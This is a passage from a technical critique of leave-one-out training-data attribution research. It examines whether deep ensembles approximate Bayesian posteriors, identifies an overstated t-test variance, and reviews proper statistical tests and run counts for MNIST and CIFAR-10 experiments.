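$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent draws for estimating an average loss. With ten runs and five checkpoints, that is about 17 draws if $\rho = 0.5$ and 11 if $\rho = 0.9$, rather than 50.

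The average p-value fell as the number of checkpoints rose. But five copies of the final network would also have lowered it, because the formula counts every checkpoint as a new draw. The result therefore doesn't show that the extra checkpoints added information.

### Do the draws come from a posterior?

A posterior requires a likelihood and a prior. Nguyen and colleagues state no prior for the weights, but their training loss implies one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct labels. Weight decay adds a penalty that matches the negative logarithm of a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Minimising the sum therefore finds a peak of the posterior, and an ensemble of $K$ networks places equal probability on $K$ peaks:

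$$q(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta\big(\theta-\theta^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a distribution with all its probability at a single point. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the trained networks should correspond to posterior peaks only when training includes regularisation, such as weight decay.

*Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning* (Izmailov, 2023) defends ensembles as approximate Bayesian model averaging, or averaging predictions over the posterior. Networks from the same loss valley often make similar predictions, so adding a second one changes the average little. Retraining from scratch reaches other valleys, whose networks make different predictions. If the aim is a good average prediction and there is time to train only a few networks, choosing varied ones makes more sense than reproducing the posterior faithfully.

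The spread of an attribution distribution depends on how much individual networks differ, and its mean depends on how much weight each valley of the loss receives. Under a posterior, the probability of drawing a network from a given valley is proportional to what *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) calls the evidence for that minimum, roughly the total posterior mass in the valley. A wide valley can therefore receive more weight than a narrow one of the same depth.

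Training weights the valleys differently. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, analysed idealised training that follows the slope of the loss smoothly, without batch noise. They proved that the final weights approach the distribution

$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is a local minimum, $\Theta_i$ is its basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which training reaches it), and $Q_0$ is the distribution of initial weights. The probability of a valley is the chance of starting in its basin. They conclude that an ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". The theorem does not cover DE-Batch, since smooth training from a single starting point would produce the same network ten times.

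The weight given to each valley of the loss affects the mean attribution. Suppose there are two valleys that training reaches equally often, but one holds ten times as much posterior mass as the other. Removing a training image raises the loss on the 6 by 0.10 in the larger valley and lowers it by 0.10 in the smaller. The mean attribution is then about 0.08 under the posterior and zero under the ensemble.

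Removing an image also changes the mass of each valley. Bayes' rule divides that mass by the probability that networks in the valley, fitted to the other images, would assign to the label of $z_j$. Suppose two valleys start with equal mass and these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. After the removal, the second valley has three times the mass of the first. If the loss on the 6 is 0.2 in the first valley and 0.6 in the second, the average loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5, even if the networks within each valley do not change. Retraining reproduces this effect only if removing the image happens to make the right share of runs end in the second valley.

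### How closely training tracks the posterior

The objection would be much weaker if training reached valleys roughly in proportion to their posterior mass. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class problems, stopping each run once the network classified every training example correctly. They then counted how often the networks produced each pattern of labels on a test set.

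For comparison, they estimated how often the same pattern would appear if one drew weights at random from the initial distribution and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. This gives a posterior whose prior is the initial distribution. They calculated it with Gaussian processes, which describe the behaviour of very wide networks. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely for several architectures, optimisers and datasets, although the posterior probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as the batch size and the optimiser.

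This is good evidence that training favours the same kinds of solution as a posterior, but weaker evidence about attributions. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same if they assign the same labels, even if their losses differ because one is much more confident. Attribution also depends on the small difference between two nearly identical posteriors. In the Gaussian example, the shift was only about a sixth of the posterior's width, so an approximation error of a tenth of that width would be more than half as large as the shift. The error cancels if it is the same with and without the measurement, but agreement between ensembles and posteriors on the full data does not establish that.

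Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights and would sample the posterior exactly if run for long enough. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so they spread the work over 512 specialised processors. On CIFAR-10, they compared its average predictions with those of methods that need less computation. The table shows how often each method agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the most probable class, and the total variation, which is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the predictions equal. Mean-field variational inference, in the third row, fits a simple bell curve to the posterior.

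| Compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Same top class | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run of the same method | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble came closer to the reference than a method that everyone accepts as Bayesian, but it did not match the reference. On corrupted versions of the images, the ensemble's top class agreed with the reference's 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a separate run of the reference method.

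The reference is uncertain too. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign of poor convergence in the predictions, but the distributions of some weights clearly differed between runs, and no test can rule out that the runs missed large regions of the posterior. Jordahn and colleagues note that later researchers have questioned whether these runs explored the full posterior.

The table's main limitation for attribution is that it compares averages. Two sets of networks can have the same average prediction while their members vary by very different amounts. Izmailov and colleagues found test images for which the probability of the correct label moved between near one and near zero across successive posterior samples. The loss on such an image would also vary widely, and the average prediction would not show this.

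### Recent work on ensembles

Research from 2025 mostly confirmed that ensembles predict well, but did not show that they match the posterior. Jordahn and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, combined them into ensembles, and added an estimate of the posterior's shape around each network. They ranked five methods by the probability each gave to unseen data, with 1 being best. Plain networks came last when used alone, with an average rank of 4.6, but plain ensembles of ten or twenty came first, with 2.2. Networks with a bell curve fitted to their checkpoints ranked worse in ensembles, dropping from 1.4 alone to 3.1 in ensembles of twenty.

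So adding variation within each valley did not improve large ensembles on familiar kinds of data. A better approximation to the posterior can predict worse, so this result does not show that plain ensembles are closer to the posterior. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 71 per cent of the corrupted images correctly, and the ensemble classified 77 per cent correctly.

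*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, accepts that ensembles don't converge to the true posterior, however many networks they contain. It adds that ensemble methods guaranteed to converge predict no better. Wild and colleagues explain this by running 20 simulated searches on a toy loss with 2,000 minima, using ordinary descent and two methods designed to converge to a well-defined target distribution. All three methods left the searches near the same minima. With each method, 16 of the 20 searches ended near a minimum that none of the others reached. Twenty searches were too few for any method to show the correct proportion near each minimum, and Nguyen and colleagues had only ten runs.

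*Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) reports almost complete overlap between an ensemble's output and an exactly known posterior in most cases tested. But that posterior is over a physical quantity the networks learned to estimate, not over their weights, so the result does not help here.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) argue in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that an ensemble is an exact posterior if the prior is learned from the data. When a prior gives positive probability only to networks that fit the training data equally well, the posterior equals the prior, because the likelihood is the same for each of these networks. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that, if the prior can take any form, the priors that make the data most probable are those concentrated on the best-fitting networks. An ensemble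 of such networks is one of these priors, so it is also its own posterior. Wild and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they held the prior fixed.

The argument is valid, but it gives little support to a Bayesian definition of attribution. If we keep the prior learned from the full data and remove $z_j$, Bayes' rule can only change the posterior weights on the same ten networks. If all ten give $z_j$ the same probability, those weights don't change, and every attribution of $z_j$ is exactly zero. To get anything like the leave-one-out attribution, we have to learn a new prior from the reduced data, which means retraining. The attribution then compares two posteriors with different priors, and Bayes' rule no longer explains the difference between them.

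### Dropping the Bayesian label

Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid these difficulties with a definition that treats training itself as the sampler. Each valley is weighted by how often training reaches it, so no other weighting has to be worked out, and every complete run with a new seed is an exact sample.

The change affects the sampling methods differently. Independent runs with new initial weights and new shuffles are exactly what the definition requires. DE-Batch samples only the narrower distribution for a single starting point. Using the earlier checkpoints is no longer justified, because a network saved after epoch 11 is a draw from 11-epoch training, not from the 15-epoch training that the engineer will use. Keeping only the final network from each run solves this but leaves ten draws instead of 50.

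Nguyen and colleagues' main argument still holds after the change. They ask whether an image's effect stands out from the variation between training runs, and retraining measures that variation directly, whether or not the networks come from a posterior.

The distribution sampled by retraining depends on the training method as well as the data, so changing the optimiser, learning rate or number of epochs changes the distribution and can change the attribution. This suits an engineer who will delete an image and retrain in the same way. Someone who wants to know what the data support regardless of how the network is trained would prefer a true posterior, but nobody can compute one for deep networks.

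### Reading an interval

Suppose the middle 95 per cent of a training image's attributions for the misread 6 lie between −0.9 and 0.3. If the distribution is over training runs, 95 per cent is the frequency with which a new pair of networks, one trained with the image and one without, will give an attribution in this range. Anyone with enough computing power can check this by training more pairs.

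If the distribution comes from posteriors, the range describes a degree of belief. Someone who accepts the prior and the likelihood should be 95 per cent sure that the attribution between two networks drawn from the posteriors lies within that range. We cannot check this by training more pairs. The two ranges can differ greatly, as they did in the Gaussian example.

Even the frequency range is hard to estimate from ten pairs of runs. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the best available range extends from the smallest of the ten attributions to the largest, and the next attribution has only a 9/11 chance, or about 82 per cent, of falling inside it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 39 pairs, or 5,889 training runs for 150 training images.

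## Testing whether an attribution differs from zero

Suppose the loss on the misread 6 averages 0.02 higher across 50 networks trained without a certain image than across 50 trained with it. The image may have helped a little, but the two averages would almost always differ even if it had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues use Student's t-test, which compares an average with its uncertainty, to decide which attributions are further from zero than chance would likely produce.

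### The test as printed

Let $a_t$ be the loss on the test image for the $t$-th network trained without $z_j$, and $b_t$ the loss for the $t$-th network trained with it. With $T$ networks on each side, the estimated mean attribution is

$$\bar a-\bar b=\frac1T\sum_{t}(a_t-b_t)$$

The paper prints the null hypothesis as $\tau = 0$. Since $\tau$ is a random variable that is almost never exactly zero, this has to mean that its average is zero. For the spread, Nguyen and colleagues use the variance given earlier, over all $T^2$ differences between a network on one side and a network on the other. With $T^2-1$ in place of $T^2$ in the denominator, it becomes the sample variance $V$, and the test statistic is

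$$t=\frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\sqrt{V/T^2}}$$

The printed numerator is $\tau - \mathbb{E}[\tau]$, which makes sense in a test against zero only if it means the distance between the estimated mean and zero. The denominator is a bigger problem because dividing the variance by $T^2$ treats the average as if it came from 2,500 independent measurements, when there are only 100 networks.

The average of all $T^2$ differences is exactly $\bar a-\bar b$, the same as the average of $T$ of them matched one to one, so forming the extra differences adds no information. Two differences that use the same network also share that network's error. If the losses on the two sides have variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ and all the networks are independent, the variances and covariances add up to

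$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar a-\bar b)=\frac{1}{T^4}\Big[T^2(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)+T^2(T-1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)\Big]=\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}{T}$$

The printed formula leaves out the second term in the bracket, which comes from the shared networks. This makes the standard error too small, and $t$ too large, by a factor of $\sqrt T$ (about 7 for $T=50$).

The table shows this for a mean effect of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on each side. These figures, like the others below that use the printed formula, are calculations, not results from the paper. The last row assumes that the five checkpoints from each run are nearly identical, so only the ten runs count as independent samples.

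| Treated as independent | Standard error | t | p-value | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 differences (printed formula) | 0.0028 | 7.1 | about 2 in a trillion | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| 50 networks per side | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.32 | −0.020 to 0.060 |
| 10 runs per side | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.074 to 0.114 |

For the same losses, the printed formula gives near certainty of an effect, while the other two formulas give no evidence of one. When an image has no effect, the printed formula gives a p-value below 0.05 about 78 per cent of the time if all 100 networks are independent, and about 90 per cent of the time if only the ten runs are independent.

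### The reported p-values err the other way

When there is no effect, a p-value from a well-calibrated test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Real effects lower that average. Even with no effects, the printed formula's p-values would average about 0.09 if the 50 networks per side were independent, and about 0.04 if only the ten runs were independent.

Nguyen and colleagues list average leave-one-out p-values for 18 experiments. Twelve of these averages exceed 0.5, and the highest is 0.786. The count might be 11, because for one of the 12, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with varied batches, the main text gives 0.487 and the full list gives 0.623. Either way, these averages are higher than the 0.5 that a calibrated test should average on a dataset where no image matters.

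Chance can explain some of the excess, because the scores in one experiment share networks and their p-values can be high or low together. If all the runs are independent, chance raises the average p-value most when the full-data networks happen to have exactly the right average loss on every test image, which removes half of the error variance from every score. Even then, the average p-value would be about 0.61, and ten of the 18 experiments exceed that.

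A more likely cause is that the runs are not independent. Runs with and without an image start from the same initial weights, and the variance over all $T^2$ differences ignores any noise that cancels between them. If much of it does cancel, a test based on that variance overstates the noise and gives p-values that are too high. If matched losses have correlation $r$ and no image has an effect, the ordinary two-sample formula gives an average p-value of

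$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r}}$$

This is 0.5 for $r=0$, 0.69 for $r=0.72$ and 0.79 for $r=0.88$. Correlations that high are plausible for MNIST runs of only 75 updates. But with the printed formula, an average of 0.69 would require a correlation above 0.99, because the matching would first have to make up for the missing factor of seven.

So the software may have used a different formula from the one in the paper. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation of a single attribution, instead of by the standard error, would give averages of 0.8 or more when nothing has an effect, and real effects could lower these to the reported range. A one-sided test could also give averages above 0.5 if removing images lowered the loss more often than it raised it. The paper alone doesn't settle which formula was used or how strongly the matched runs correlate. The code that Nguyen and colleagues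 have published would show how they computed the p-value, and the correlation could be calculated from the saved losses.

Until someone checks, the low p-values need as much caution as the high ones. In one MNIST experiment, where only the batches varied, the average p-value was 0.025, but the printed formula gives averages nearly that low when there are no effects. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from this average that almost every training image consistently influences every test image. That would follow if the test were calibrated. Pairs without an effect would then average 0.5, so at most 5 per cent of pairs could lack one.

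Multiplying every $t$ by the same factor of $\sqrt T$ does not change the ranking of pairs within an experiment, so the pairs with the lowest p-values are still those with the largest means relative to the independent-draw noise. The formula does change which pairs pass the 5 per cent threshold.

### What a p-value says about an image

Even with a correct test, a high p-value would not show that an image has no influence. In the example above, with ten independent runs per side, an image with a true effect of 0.02 would reach significance only about 7 per cent of the time, barely more often than the 5 per cent for an image with no effect. If it did reach significance, its estimated effect would be at least 0.094 in size, nearly five times the true value. Significant effects from small experiments therefore tend to be exaggerated.

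A low p-value, on the other hand, can accompany an effect too small to matter. Suppose the difference in loss between matched runs has a standard deviation of only 0.001. An average difference of 0.0005 over 50 seeds then has a t-value of 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.001, even though a change of 0.0005 is negligible compared with the loss of 2.0 on the misread 6.

Nguyen and colleagues use the p-value to measure noise, with a larger p-value meaning that noise dominates more. This works only for comparing pairs tested with the same number of runs, because more runs tend to lower the p-value of any real effect but don't change the signal-to-noise ratio of a single retraining.

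The difference affects which pairs count as low-noise, because Nguyen and colleagues select pairs with a p-value of at most 0.05 and recommend evaluating attribution methods on them. With 50 independent networks per side and the ordinary formula, a pair that just passes has a mean attribution of 0.28 standard deviations. Deleting the image and retraining once would move the loss in the expected direction about 61 per cent of the time. For a pair that just passes the printed test, this falls to about 52 per cent. A better approach would be to select pairs by a minimum signal-to-noise ratio and use the test only to check that the estimate is reliable.

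An average p-value over many pairs is even harder to interpret. For MNIST with varied initial weights, the average was 0.331. If the test were calibrated, this average could arise because a third of the pairs had unmistakable effects and the rest had none, or because every pair had a modest effect. A histogram of the p-values can distinguish these cases, and Nguyen and colleagues provide one for each experiment.

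### The run as the unit

A valid test has to be based on what the experimenter drew at random. Sharma treats the random seed as the unit of randomisation, and the same choice suits attribution. Ten seeds therefore give ten units, however many checkpoints each run saves. The simplest approach is to average the losses across each run's checkpoints and use that average as the run's only value in the test.

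*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network that has memory with one that does not, both trained by reinforcement learning with the same 30 seeds. It splits the variation in scores into parts due to the seed, the map, the combination of the two, and chance in the evaluation. The same method could be applied to attributions, with test images in place of maps. An engineer could then tell whether an image's measured effect is uncertain because training runs differ or because each run's loss fluctuates from checkpoint to checkpoint. Saving more checkpoints would reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

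The choice of what to randomize also limits what the result applies to. When only the batches vary, as in DE-Batch, even a valid test applies only to networks trained from one set of initial weights. Claiming an effect on networks in general requires several sets of initial weights, with each set treated as one unit of analysis.

### Pairing runs by seed

If each seed produces one run with the image and one without, the test can use the difference within each pair, $d_k = a_k - b_k$:

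$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt K}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ differences. The test assumes that the seeds are independent and that the differences are roughly normal or fairly numerous. It needs no assumption about the correlation within pairs, because $s_d$ already reflects it. Normality is worth checking when there are only ten seeds, since a single network that is confidently wrong about the 6 can have a loss many times larger than the others.

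The gain from pairing depends on a positive correlation within pairs, as with the common random numbers described earlier. *FlowCred* (2026), a method for training text-to-video models, relies on the same effect when it scores rival prompts under common seeds. If there is no correlation, pairing loses only a little power. Ten pairs leave nine degrees of freedom, while two independent groups of ten leave 18, so the threshold for $t$ rises from 2.10 to 2.26. A correlation of about 0.14 makes up for that. Nguyen and colleagues could apply the paired test to the runs they already have.

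*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for large language models, includes a paired leave-one-out experiment. For each of 50 seeds, it trains GPT-2 small once on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and then 50 more times, leaving out one randomly chosen passage each time, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed share their initial weights, the order of the passages and the division into batches. Deleting a passage shrinks its batch from eight to seven and leaves every later batch unchanged. If the remaining passages moved up to fill the gap, all the later batches would change, and the runs would differ for a reason unrelated to what the model learned from the deleted passage. The experiment also disables dropout and uses repeatable arithmetic.

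*LoRIF* uses these runs to evaluate attribution methods rather than to test single passages, though the design would suit such tests well. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the 487 test passages while keeping the 50 seeds fixed, so they show how the results might change with other test passages but not with other training runs.

The test above compares each run without an image to the full-data run with the same seed. When every training image has been removed in turn, one can instead subtract the seed's average loss over all the runs with an image removed. In the MNIST experiment this average covers 150 runs, so it adds almost no noise, and the variance of the comparison falls by about half if all the runs of a seed are equally correlated. Vary and colleagues centre their losses in a similar way when several data subsets share a seed, which cancels the part of the seed's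 effect common to all subsets. The new comparison tests whether an image's effect differs from that of the average training image rather than from zero, which is just as useful to an engineer deciding which images to inspect first.

### Independent runs and permutation tests

If the runs with and without the image use different seeds, Welch's test is the usual choice:

$$t=\frac{\bar a-\bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/K_a+s_b^2/K_b}}$$

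Welch's t-test allows the runs with and without an example to have different variances and to differ in number ($K_a$ and $K_b$). The variances can differ because removing an example can change the spread of the losses as well as their average. Using different numbers of runs can make better use of computing time. All 150 comparisons on MNIST use the full-data runs, so adding more of these improves every score. The best ratio is about $\sqrt{150}$, or 12 full-data runs for each run without a given image. Raising the number of full-data runs from 10 to 122 adds 7 per cent to the total computing time and cuts the variance of each attribution by 46 per cent. It also reduces the correlation between the errors of different scores from 0.5 to less than 0.1. However, if runs with matched seeds have a correlation above about 0.46, pairing ten seeds is more precise.

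Permutation tests don't assume a normal distribution. In a paired design, if the image makes no difference to training, the labels "with" and "without" are interchangeable within each pair. One can flip the signs of the differences in every possible way, compute the average each time, and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Ten seeds allow 1,024 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With independent runs, one reshuffles the 20 labels instead, which can be done in 184,756 ways and lowers the minimum to about 0.00001. All the checkpoints of a run have to be relabeled together, or the test wrongly counts them as separate draws.

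The null hypothesis here, that removing the image leaves the whole distribution of losses unchanged, is stricter than the t-test's. A low p-value may therefore reflect a change in the spread rather than the mean. Tests can also target the whole distribution deliberately, as Panda and colleagues do by measuring how easily two distributions can be told apart.

### Testing 135,000 pairs at once

If no image had any effect, a calibrated test of all 135,000 MNIST pairs at the 5 per cent level would produce about 6,750 false positives. The printed formula would produce about 105,000, even with 50 fully independent networks on each side.

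The false positives would come in clusters, because the scores all use the same full-data networks. If all runs are independent and those networks' average loss on the 6 equals its true value, fewer than one of the 150 training images will pass the test by chance, on average. If the average loss is too high by two standard errors, about 33 will pass, and all of them will seem to have harmed the prediction. An engineer who sees this result might well think that many of the labels are wrong.

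The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests, which leaves a threshold of about 0.0000004. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5 per cent, however the tests depend on one another. A permutation test with ten seeds cannot reach that threshold. A paired test needs at least 23 seeds, and a test with independent runs needs at least 13 on each side.

An engineer who plans to inspect the flagged images by hand can tolerate some false positives if most of the flags are right. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs that pass. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

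$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. The $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values then pass. If 1,000 of the 135,000 pass at $q=0.05$, the largest p-value among them is at most 0.00037. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, and two-sided tests that share networks may not qualify. A more cautious version holds under any dependence but divides $q$ by about 12 for this many tests. In both versions the guarantee concerns the average over many experiments. Because false positives cluster, a single experiment can contain a much larger share.

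A sign-flipping test can account for this clustering. For each training image, the test flips the sign of a seed's difference for all 900 test images together, which preserves the correlations between them. For each pattern of flips, it records the largest absolute t-value over the 900 images. An observed t-value must exceed 95 per cent of these maxima in absolute value to be significant. Correcting for the 150 training images as well requires at least 13 seeds.

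Often the best remedy is to run fewer tests. An engineer who only wants to explain the misread 6 needs 150 tests instead of 135,000, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00033.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

Sometimes it is useful to conclude that removing an image from the training set would not matter. A confidence interval can support that conclusion, but a high p-value does not. In the example with 50 independent networks per side, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.020 to 0.060, which includes both zero and an effect three times the estimate.

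An equivalence test turns this into a formal decision. Before looking at the results, the engineer chooses a margin within which an effect would not matter, say 0.05 in either direction. The engineer then declares the effect negligible at the 5 per cent level if the whole 90 per cent interval lies within that margin. The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 5 per cent each. In the example, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.013 to 0.053, so the engineer can't conclude either that the image matters or that it doesn't.

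The number of runs needed depends heavily on the margin. Suppose the true effect is zero and the standard deviation is 0.1 on each side. An 80 per cent chance of showing that the effect lies within 0.05 of zero then requires about 69 independent runs per side, while a margin of 0.02 requires about 430.

### How many runs an effect needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the number of seeds is roughly

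$$K\approx\frac{15.7\,(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the mean effect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss on each side and $r$ is the correlation between matched runs, which is zero for independent runs. The table gives the number of runs per side, with a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data.

| Effect relative to the standard deviation | Independent runs | Paired, r = 0.5 | Paired, r = 0.9 |
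|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 34 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 199 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 1,571 | 787 | 159 |

The running example, with an effect of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, is in the middle row. Testing all 150 MNIST images for effects of that size would take 59,494 independent runs, or 6,342 paired runs with a correlation of 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues used 1,510 runs. A Bonferroni correction for 135,000 tests would multiply the numbers for independent runs by about 4.5.

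In the earlier Gaussian example, about 300 draws per side gave an expected t-value of 2, but the actual t-value falls below its expected value about half the time. Detecting the measurement's effect with 80 per cent probability takes about 590 draws per side.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that about this many runs are enough to detect leave-one-out effects in a real, though small, problem. They trained a simple network on a dataset about the strength of concrete, choosing seeds independently for the full and reduced data. They then compared the average outputs after retraining with the averages their method predicted. As the number of seeds rose into the hundreds, the correlation between the two approached 90 per cent. Independent seeds are therefore workable when each run takes little compute, even though they don't cancel any noise. The result also suggests that some earlier failures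 to find leave-one-out effects came from using too few runs.

For larger networks, it makes sense to split the runs into two stages. Ten paired seeds for all 150 images take 1,510 runs and give a rough estimate of the correlation $r$. The engineer can then choose the 20 images with the largest estimated effects on the 6 and retrain with and without each of them on 100 new seeds, which takes 2,100 runs instead of the 15,100 needed for all 150 images. The final test should use only the new seeds, since the images reached the second stage partly because chance inflated their estimated effects on the old ones.

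## Leave-one-out experiments: how often the signal exceeds the noise

Nguyen and colleagues removed each training image in turn and measured the effect on every test image. Most earlier studies had used only a few test images to compare estimators with retraining, and Koh and Liang had used just one. The MNIST task has three kinds of digit, 150 training images and 900 test images. The CIFAR-10 task has 500 training images and 500 test images.

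The experiments used two small convolutional networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with three, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. The transformer was pretrained on other images, then adapted to each task with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

CIFAR-10 is a much harder task than MNIST. The two-layer network fits at least 99 per cent of the training images in both, but it correctly classifies 97 per cent of the MNIST test images and only 38 per cent of the CIFAR-10 ones. The transformer reaches 94 per cent on MNIST and 89 per cent on CIFAR-10.

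Nguyen and colleagues summarise each experiment by its average p-value over all train-test pairs. An average near zero means most pairs show an effect. An average above 0.5 points to chance or the flaws in the test described earlier, not a weak signal.

### Initial weights and batch order

These are the average leave-one-out p-values for the two-layer network:

| Data | New initial weights | New batch order only |
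|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 150 images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 0.692 | 0.487 or 0.623 |

For CIFAR-10 with new batch orders, Nguyen and colleagues report 0.487 in their main results but 0.623 in their comparison of models and full list of experiments. In the comparison, they describe the CIFAR-10 runs as having no checkpoint sampling, which would mean one network per run instead of five, but in the full list they describe 0.623 as including the checkpoints. It is more plausible that 0.623 excludes them, because they found that using fewer checkpoints raises the p-values. If so, 0.487 is the figure to compare with 0.692.

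With either figure, new initial weights gave higher p-values than new batch orders, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initial weights cause more of the variation. The difference is largest on MNIST. An average p-value of 0.025 means that at least half of the pairs had a p-value of 0.05 or below and so passed the test. But the flaws in the test make even this result uncertain.

The conclusion may also depend on the training runs being short. The CIFAR-10 runs have more than six times as many updates as the MNIST runs, and the gap between the two sources is smaller for CIFAR-10.

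*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides a comparison from much longer training, using a language model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With five models per condition, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Because five models leave each of these figures uncertain by about a third, there could still be a moderate difference between them, but they agree with the results of Summers and Dinneen.

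### Training set size

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of training images, using the two-layer network and new initial weights for each run.

| MNIST images | Average p-value | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 images | Average p-value | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.058 | 95.3% | 100 | 0.665 | 26.0% |
| 60 | 0.421 | 97.0% | 200 | 0.552 | 32.8% |
| 90 | 0.714 | 93.9% | 300 | 0.543 | 36.0% |
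| 120 | 0.675 | 94.1% | 400 | 0.619 | 36.2% |
| 150 | 0.331 | 97.0% | 500 | 0.692 | 37.7% |
| 180 | 0.374 | 98.5% | 600 | 0.665 | 39.4% |

They find that noise rises and then falls as the dataset grows. They attribute the rise to the batches, since a larger dataset can be divided into batches in more ways. This is consistent with the smallest MNIST experiment, where all 30 images fit into one batch of 32, so shuffling can't change which images the network processes together. But it doesn't explain why the average p-value drops from 0.675 at 120 images to 0.331 at 150, even though the number of possible divisions keeps growing. When they varied only the batches at 150 images, the average p-value was 0.025, so batch order can hardly be the main source of noise at that size.

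They attribute the later fall in p-values to lower variance in the attributions, because each image has a small effect in a larger dataset. But a smaller variance lowers the p-value only if the noise shrinks faster than the effect. In the Gaussian example, the effect shrinks faster, so p-values should rise with dataset size.

The experiment on all 60,000 MNIST training images also counts against this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs, formed from 100 training images and ten test images, and found an average p-value of 0.761. They also attribute this high value to the small effect of each image. Small effects can't explain both a fall in p-values at 150 images and a rise at 60,000 unless something else changes. The result at 60,000 images is unsurprising because, in the Gaussian example, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 times smaller at that size than at 150, which is far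 too small for ten runs to reveal the effect.

Random variation in which images were chosen may explain the MNIST figures better. Test accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.9 per cent when the training set grew from 60 to 90 images, a much larger change than the uncertainty between runs of about half a percentage point. Adding images from the same source rarely does that much harm, so the experiments probably used different samples of images, some harder than others. The two training set sizes with the lowest accuracy, 90 and 120, also have the highest p-values.

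With only one sample per dataset size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the particular images. The number of updates also changes with size, from 15 for 30 images to 90 for 180. In their appendix, Nguyen and colleagues observe no connection between dataset size and the distribution of p-values. That is the better reading of the table, and the CIFAR-10 columns support it. Repeating each size with several random samples of images would measure the effect properly, though every repeat needs hundreds or thousands of training runs.

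### Larger models

Nguyen and colleagues also compare the three models at a fixed dataset size:

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 0.025 | 0.623 |
| Three convolutional layers | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | 0.786 | 0.777 |

They conclude that attributions become less reliable as models become more complex. For the third convolutional layer, the evidence is doubtful because their descriptions of the runs conflict. In this comparison, they say that all the runs differ only in their batches, but in the full list of experiments and the list of accuracies, they say that the three-layer runs have new initial weights.

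If those two lists are right, the three-layer network should be compared with the two-layer network under new initial weights. The average then changes from 0.331 to 0.370 on MNIST and from 0.692 to 0.687 on CIFAR-10. The extra layer would have made almost no difference, and most of the increase from 0.025 to 0.370 on MNIST would come from varying the initial weights.

According to all the lists, only the batches varied for the transformer, so its MNIST result is more comparable with the two-layer network's 0.025. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a larger model's larger parameter space amplifies the noise. But a p-value depends on the ratio of effect to noise, and the effect may have been smaller. A pretrained transformer already recognises many shapes, so one more image of a 6 may have little effect on it. It also fitted only 94.5 per cent of the MNIST training images, compared with more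 than 99 per cent for the two-layer network, which suggests that individual images influenced it less.

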